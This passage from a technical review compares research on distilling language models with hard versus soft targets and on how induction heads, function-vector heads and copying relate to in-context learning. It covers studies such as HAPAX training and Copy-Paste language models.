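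The comparison therefore shows that their rule is a poor choice for improving reasoning in mid-training. It gives little evidence about whether the rule works for the purpose they designed it for, because He and colleagues did not test counterfactual questions or searches through long texts.

### Hard and soft targets in a larger model

Yuan and colleagues compared hard and soft targets in a larger student, with 24 billion parameters, 4.5 billion of them active for each token. They had pruned it from DeepSeek V3 in three rounds and trained it on a teacher's targets after each round. They then trained one copy of this model on hard targets alone and another on soft targets alone, for 100 billion tokens each. The teacher was DeepSeek V3.1 Base, which has no instruction tuning.

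The distilled copy did better on DROP, with 53.4 against 51.6, but worse on RACE, with 45.7 against 46.9. The researchers group DROP with local reading comprehension, where the answer depends on a few specific words in the passage. The advantage on DROP seems to come from the teacher's choice of token and not from the softness of the labels, because the score rose to 54.8 when they used only the teacher's top token as a hard label. This partly fits Goyal and colleagues' concern about soft labels, since a teacher can help a student read from a passage, but spreading its probability can reduce that help.

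On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the starting model solved 30.0% within 16 attempts, the distilled copy 30.9% and the hard-target copy 60.8%. These results seem to contradict Goyal and colleagues' finding that distillation makes answers more usefully varied, but distillation barely changed the model's score.

The model had already been through several rounds of distillation, so training on another 100 billion tokens with the same kind of supervision may have added little. The hard targets might also have taught it how to present an answer. The 16-attempt test gives no worked examples, and the gap was much smaller on a related test with four worked examples in the prompt (43.4% for the hard-target copy and 40.6% for the distilled one). The distilled copy evidently had much of the necessary mathematical ability but used it poorly without examples.

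### Routing by token and by subject

Yuan and colleagues next trained a single student on both hard and soft targets. In the simplest version, they used hard targets for all mathematics and code and soft targets for everything else. They also tried two ways of choosing separately for each token. They used hard targets either where the teacher's entropy was low, as Goyal and colleagues had done, or where the teacher gave a high probability to the actual next token.

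Unlike Goyal and colleagues, they used soft targets with no hard targets mixed in wherever the teacher supervised the student. These are some of the results:

| Where the student gets hard targets | DROP | RACE | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 51.6 | 46.9 | 44.0 | 84.4 |
| Nowhere | 53.4 | 45.7 | 39.7 | 63.0 |
| Mathematics and code | 53.4 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 83.2 |
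| Entropy below 0.1 (about 30% of tokens) | 53.2 | 45.8 | 39.7 | 70.4 |
| Entropy below 0.5 (about 50%) | 51.4 | 39.3 | 43.9 | 69.4 |
| Probability above 0.37 (about 70%) | 54.5 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 74.0 |
| Probability above 0.99 (about 30%) | 52.7 | 45.8 | 40.8 | 73.0 |

Routing by subject kept the distilled copy's advantage on DROP and nearly all of the hard-target copy's advantage on mathematics. It also had the highest average over 13 standard benchmarks, 62.3, compared with 61.7 for hard targets on all tokens and 61.5 for soft targets on all tokens. Neither token rule reliably matched the better of those two simple methods, and the higher entropy cutoff lowered the RACE score by more than six points.

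The last row of the table shows roughly how noisy these results are. Its rule replaces the soft target only where the teacher already gives the right token a probability of about 99% or more. The student's targets are therefore almost identical to those in the "nowhere" row, yet the MATH-500 scores differ by ten points. Yuan and colleagues also report 68.4 elsewhere for what appears to be the same fully distilled model. The benefit of subject routing on MATH-500 is larger than these differences, but many of the smaller gaps between rules may be noise.

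The token rules may have failed on mathematics because of which tokens kept soft targets. Even the rule that used hard targets on 70% of tokens lost about half of the hard targets' advantage. It kept soft targets on the 30% where the teacher gave the actual next token the least probability, and the two kinds of target differ most on those tokens. Routing by subject puts hard targets on every token of a solution, including steps that the teacher would not have chosen.

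Yuan and colleagues suggest another reason. Developers often pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence to use computing time efficiently, and let the model attend across the boundaries. A teacher's entropy at one token may then depend partly on an unrelated document. This noise does not affect subject labels. If the problem is serious, it would also affect routing for copying, because a teacher might copy from the wrong document.

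### Entropy and agreement with the text

A teacher's entropy measures how spread out its probabilities are, regardless of which token it favors. Suppose the actual next token is "Gym". A teacher that gives "Gym" 98% and "hospital" 2% has the same entropy as one that gives "hospital" 98% and "Gym" 2%. The hard target changes almost nothing in the first case but corrects a serious error in the second. The teacher's probability for the actual next token distinguishes the two cases and takes no additional computation.

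Yuan and colleagues found that using this probability gave steadier results, with no collapse like the one on RACE. He and colleagues found that entropy worked better than checking whether the teacher's top prediction was right, a check that lowered factual recall by five points. But the two studies used agreement for different decisions. Yuan and colleagues used it to decide where to remove the teacher, and He and colleagues used it to decide where to rely on the teacher.

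Neither approach is ideal for copying. Removing soft targets wherever the teacher agrees with the text leaves the teacher's copying errors in place. Using hard targets wherever the teacher disagrees would correct those errors, but it would also give the student only hard labels at many positions where the teacher disagreed because the text took one of several reasonable continuations. A teacher's distribution is most useful at those positions.

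### How far the studies conflict

The three studies trained different students for different purposes:

| | Goyal and colleagues | He and colleagues, mid-training | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | Random weights | Trained on 4 trillion tokens | Pruned and repeatedly distilled |
| Main teachers | 8B, no instruction tuning | 7B and 13B, instruction-tuned | 671B, no instruction tuning |
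| Training tokens | Up to 1 trillion | 60 billion | 100 billion |
| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tests of reading from context | BABILong, counterfactual questions, DROP, RACE | DROP | DROP, RACE |

Only Goyal and colleagues applied routing while copying circuits were forming. The other two studies can show how routing affects what the student had already learned, which probably included copying circuits.

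The kind of teacher also matters. Goyal and colleagues found that instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B made better teachers than the base version, even on general benchmarks. The students' different starting points may explain why using the teacher for mathematics helped in one study and hurt in another. Before mid-training, the student in He and colleagues' study scored only 3.2 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, while its 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.2, so it could learn a great deal from the teacher's confident steps in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues' student already scored 68.3 and had learned from a teacher before.

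The experiments roughly agree where they overlap most closely. Goyal and colleagues found that hard targets on 30% of tokens reduced the benefits of distillation, and Yuan and colleagues' similar rule gave no reliable improvement. None of the three found a consistent gain on DROP from removing the teacher where it was most certain. Neither later study included tests like BABILong or the counterfactual questions, so they neither confirm nor contradict the gains on those.

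The best rule may also change during training. *EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives low-entropy tokens more weight in the distillation loss early on and high-entropy tokens more weight later. It also lowers the temperature where the teacher is certain, which keeps the teacher's labels sharp. Students trained this way followed instructions better than students trained with ordinary distillation, but the method was tested on about 12,500 instruction examples, not on pretraining. In pretraining, the early emphasis on low-entropy tokens would fall in the period when copying circuits form. This could help if the teacher copies well, since the student would get more practice on tokens the context determines.

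A training program could target copying directly by using hard targets alone wherever the current token has occurred before and the same token follows it again. This rule would not need the teacher's entropy, and it would include the positions where the teacher fails to copy, which Goyal and colleagues' rule tends to miss. Comparing a student trained this way with one that gets hard targets on an equal number of random positions would show whether soft labels on copied tokens lower the scores.

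## How much in-context learning depends on copying circuits

Even if soft targets hinder copying, they may not harm every kind of in-context learning. In literal copying, a model repeats a string from the prompt, even a random one. In retrieval, it answers a question by finding the relevant information in the prompt, such as a name in a passage. In rule inference, it works out from examples what to do with a new input. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy because the prompt doesn't contain it.

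Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major role in all of this, but they never removed heads from their full-scale models.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran removal experiments on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's attention heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3% with those heads' average outputs on unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

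In one task, the model sees short letter sequences with the label "Foo" if they repeat a pair of letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they are random, and then has to label a new sequence. In another, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. No example shares a word with the new item, so matching identical words is not enough. These are Llama-3-8B's accuracies in percent:

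| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Word categories, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word categories, 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

The paper's main figure of about 32% refers to a drop of 31.6 percentage points on letter pairs. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so disabling ten heads removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. InternLM2-20B fell less on the same task, from 88.1% to 73.4%.

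Removing induction heads also made examples less useful on most of the ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1% of heads took away 64% of the benefit of ten examples, while removing random heads took away 12%.

This is good evidence that the removed heads matter, but it doesn't distinguish inferring the rule from retrieving the label. The right label always appears in the prompt, so a model that has classified a new sequence as a "Foo" case can still use an induction head to copy the word "Foo".

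Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether the damage came specifically from losing the copying pattern. They left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. With the top 1% of heads blocked in this way, accuracy on letter pairs fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as with full removal. However, the block also stops the final position from attending to the examples' labels, so it would also disable a head that uses those labels to identify the task without copying any of them.

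### Heads that represent the task

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as giving a country's capital. Adding it to a model's internal vectors often lets the model perform the task without useful examples.

To find the heads that carry such vectors, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the rule, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer:

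$$S = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\; a := \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer, $a$ the head's output and $\bar{a}$ its average for the task.

In seven of the 12 models (70 million to 7 billion parameters), the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores did not overlap with the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. In the other five, 5–15% of the heads were the same. The two scores were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Removing a model's strongest induction heads can therefore also remove some of the function-vector heads, which represent the task.

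Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and separately removed function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

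The results differed for the in-context learning score, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, this score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. The score therefore measures something different from accuracy on few-shot tasks (tasks explained by a few examples). The equal gains that Lu and Liu's distilled students showed early and late in a text give some evidence about copying, but little about rule inference.

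Some of the ten heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed from Llama-3-8B may have been function-vector heads, which they did not control for. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the missing control may not explain the whole disagreement.

Induction heads could still matter while the model is learning, which experiments that remove heads from finished models cannot test. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector heads. If so, a teacher that hindered copying circuits early in training could harm rule inference later, even though the finished model hardly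 uses induction heads for it.

### Training without the loss on copied tokens

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it by suppressing copying throughout training. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token $x_j$ that completes a repeated pair, meaning that

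$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j .$$

If "at Gym" has already occurred, HAPAX gives the model no training signal for predicting the second "Gym" after "at". A routing rule aimed at copying would do the opposite and use hard targets for these tokens.

The main models had a billion parameters and trained on 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX removed 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%, from the loss.

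HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. If the current token has occurred before, the loss counts the next token only when it differs from every token that followed the earlier occurrences. Copying is therefore always wrong wherever the loss applies, and training lowers the copied token's logit. A soft target only weakens the training signal that raises this logit, so HAPAX is a far stronger intervention.

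Aoyama and colleagues found that circuits formed when about 1% to 15% of tokens completed a repeated pair, depending on how reliable copying was. The 31.7% is above that range, although their contexts were much shorter and many repeated pairs are common phrases that a model can predict without copying. Even so, ordinary text seems to provide far more opportunities to learn copying than are needed for the circuit to form, which makes it less likely that somewhat softer labels would prevent it from forming.

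### What the HAPAX models could still do

The HAPAX model was much worse at literal copying. When a sequence of 25 random tokens was repeated, its accuracy at the end of training was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In a stricter version, Şahin and colleagues also left out tokens that completed nearly identical pairs, such as those that differ only by a leading space. This removed 52.5% of all tokens from the loss and lowered copying accuracy by 89%.

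This drop came from which tokens were left out, not how many. Another model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, copied with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

The HAPAX model also had only one attention head with a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

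The HAPAX model was also worse at retrieval. Şahin and colleagues used 28 tasks in which the answer is in the prompt, with five examples each. The ordinary model did significantly better on 23 of them and the HAPAX model on one. Accuracy at choosing the first of three words fell from 94.9% with the ordinary model to 19.1% with HAPAX, which is worse than picking at random. It fell from 72.0% to 19.9% at finding a person's name in a sentence, and from 14.5% to 5.4% on the reading test SQuAD. At 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary model was significantly better on all 28 tasks.

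Since losing much of the ability to copy lowers SQuAD scores this much, the higher SQuAD score of Goyal and colleagues' distilled student is good evidence that distillation did not seriously damage its copying.

Rule inference held up much better. Şahin and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks that ask for something other than a stretch of the new input, such as a translation or a plural. An example can still happen to contain the right answer, so they ran each task again with such examples excluded. These are the average accuracies of the billion-parameter models in percent:

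| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying texts (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

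When a task has few possible answers, which model does better depends on whether the examples can include the right answer. One task asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four answers, so a model can often succeed by repeating an answer from the examples. The ordinary model scored 23.9% and the HAPAX model 1.4%. When the right answer is excluded from the examples, repeating an earlier answer is always wrong, as it is in HAPAX training. The ordinary model then scored 0% and the HAPAX model 3.5%, so the ordinary model's apparent skill came from copying.

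Because of this bias, the HAPAX model's lead in the last two columns probably overstates its ability to infer rules. The word-form and translation tasks give a fairer comparison, since their answers rarely repeat and excluding the repeats changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model was ahead on both, perhaps because the ordinary model sometimes copied an answer from the examples when it should have produced a new one.

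The larger models showed the same pattern. At 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2% and the ordinary one 23.0%. With the right answer excluded, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%.

HAPAX did not delay rule inference either. With the right answer excluded, accuracy began to rise at about the same time in both billion-parameter models. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and they mattered more for these tasks than the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Function-vector heads can therefore form without a sudden rise in strong induction heads first. Weak induction might still be necessary, because HAPAX did not remove all prefix matching.

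Şahin and colleagues found that ordinary and HAPAX models had similar in-context learning scores on tokens that copying could not predict. The score across all tokens would have been misleading. In two further runs with other random seeds, the drop in loss reached about 0.42 in the ordinary models, but in the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and then turned negative.

If models can still infer rules after training that penalizes copying, soft targets are unlikely to harm rule inference by modestly weakening copying circuits. HAPAX cannot rule out that soft targets might harm it in some other way. Many of the accuracies were also low, and models large enough to infer harder rules might depend on copying differently.

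### Adding practice in copying

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, first released in 2025 and revised in March 2026, Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz did the opposite by adding copying practice to pretraining. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, in the same order or reversed. At the start of training, half of the natural texts came with a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size trained for the same number of updates on the same total amount of text, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

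The results for the billion-parameter models, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Training text | 14 standard benchmarks | 19 function probes | Perplexity | Change on probes without top induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 24.2 | 20.0 | 14.1 | −19.5% |
| With same-order copies | 23.9 | 15.2 | 14.9 | −14.5% |
| With reversed copies | 23.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 | −12.9% |
| With both | 24.3 | 14.9 | 14.9 | −8.7% |

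The function probes are simple tasks with ten examples each. Ten of the 19 require the model to pick an item from a list, so they test retrieval as well as rule inference. Copying practice did not help even on these list tasks. For example, accuracy at choosing the first of three items was 69.4% with natural text only and 52.4% with same-order copies.

More induction activity did not reliably improve in-context learning. The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number in the models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters. On the function probes, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 with natural text only, 7.8 with same-order copies and 10.4 with a mixture of both kinds.

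The billion-parameter results are harder to interpret because the snippets did not clearly increase induction activity at that size. Among the strongest heads in each layer, 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model, but only six did in the model with same-order copies. The lower probe scores are therefore not evidence that extra induction heads are useless or harmful. Same-order and reversed copies lowered probe scores by similar amounts, which suggests a shared cause. The most likely one is that random tokens displaced useful text, a possibility that Sabry and Belz acknowledge.

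The last column of the table shows how much each model relied on its induction heads. Removing the strongest head in every layer lowered the natural-text model's probe score by 19.5%, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it by 4%. The models with snippets lost less, perhaps because several heads did the same job. Sabry and Belz conclude that a training method can make a circuit more visible without making the model depend on it more. But induction heads don't explain the natural-text model's whole advantage, because even without its strongest heads it scored about 16.1, still above the intact models with snippets.

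### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built a copying component into the output of a transformer. Besides the usual prediction over the vocabulary, their models have a Copy-Paste head, which uses the model's final vector to choose among the earlier positions in the text. If $\alpha_t(\tau)$ is the weight that it gives to position $\tau$, the probability of copying token $v$ is the total weight on positions where $v$ occurs:

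$$p_{\mathrm{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction,

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda_t)\, p_{\mathrm{vocab}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\mathrm{copy}}(v) ,$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates at each position. There are no special labels for copying. The model learns when and what to copy from the usual next-token loss with hard targets.

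Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences that repeat once. They counted an attention head as an induction head if it put more than 30% of its attention on the right position. On sequences of 128 tokens in total, the Copy-Paste models had four induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The Copy-Paste models with full attention still predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length, while the ordinary full-attention model got worse as sequences grew longer. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model's loss was 13.8, higher than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token the same probability.

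The count is misleading here because it leaves out the component that does much of the copying. A head count can also mislead for an ordinary distilled student, which has no such component. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried adding a loss term that penalized prefix-matching attention. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the models still learned to copy random sequences by attending to a neighboring position. Copying can also be spread over many heads. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first, and total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed.

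Prefix-matching scores, which Goyal and colleagues' comparison lacks, would therefore not settle whether their students copy equally well. A distilled student could copy just as accurately with fewer induction heads, or less accurately with the same number. Testing the student on repeated random sequences would measure copying directly, and using sequences of several lengths would also show whether copying weakens with distance.

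Built-in copying also improved retrieval from long texts. The full-attention model's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 32.0% on BABILong, one of the tests on which Goyal and colleagues' distilled student fell behind. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, the score for tasks with examples rose from 20.7 to 28.3. The average over seven standard benchmarks, which depend less on the prompt, rose only from 62.5% to 63.1%.

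Better copying may not account for all of these gains, because the Copy-Paste models were also more accurate at predicting tokens they didn't copy. Godey and Artzi attribute much of the improvement to a better training signal. An ordinary output layer compresses the gradient from tens of thousands of logits into a much shorter vector, and in their measurements this lost over 99% of its magnitude. The Copy-Paste head gives the gradient a second route into the rest of the model. When Godey and Artzi blocked that route during training but kept the head, most of the benefit disappeared.
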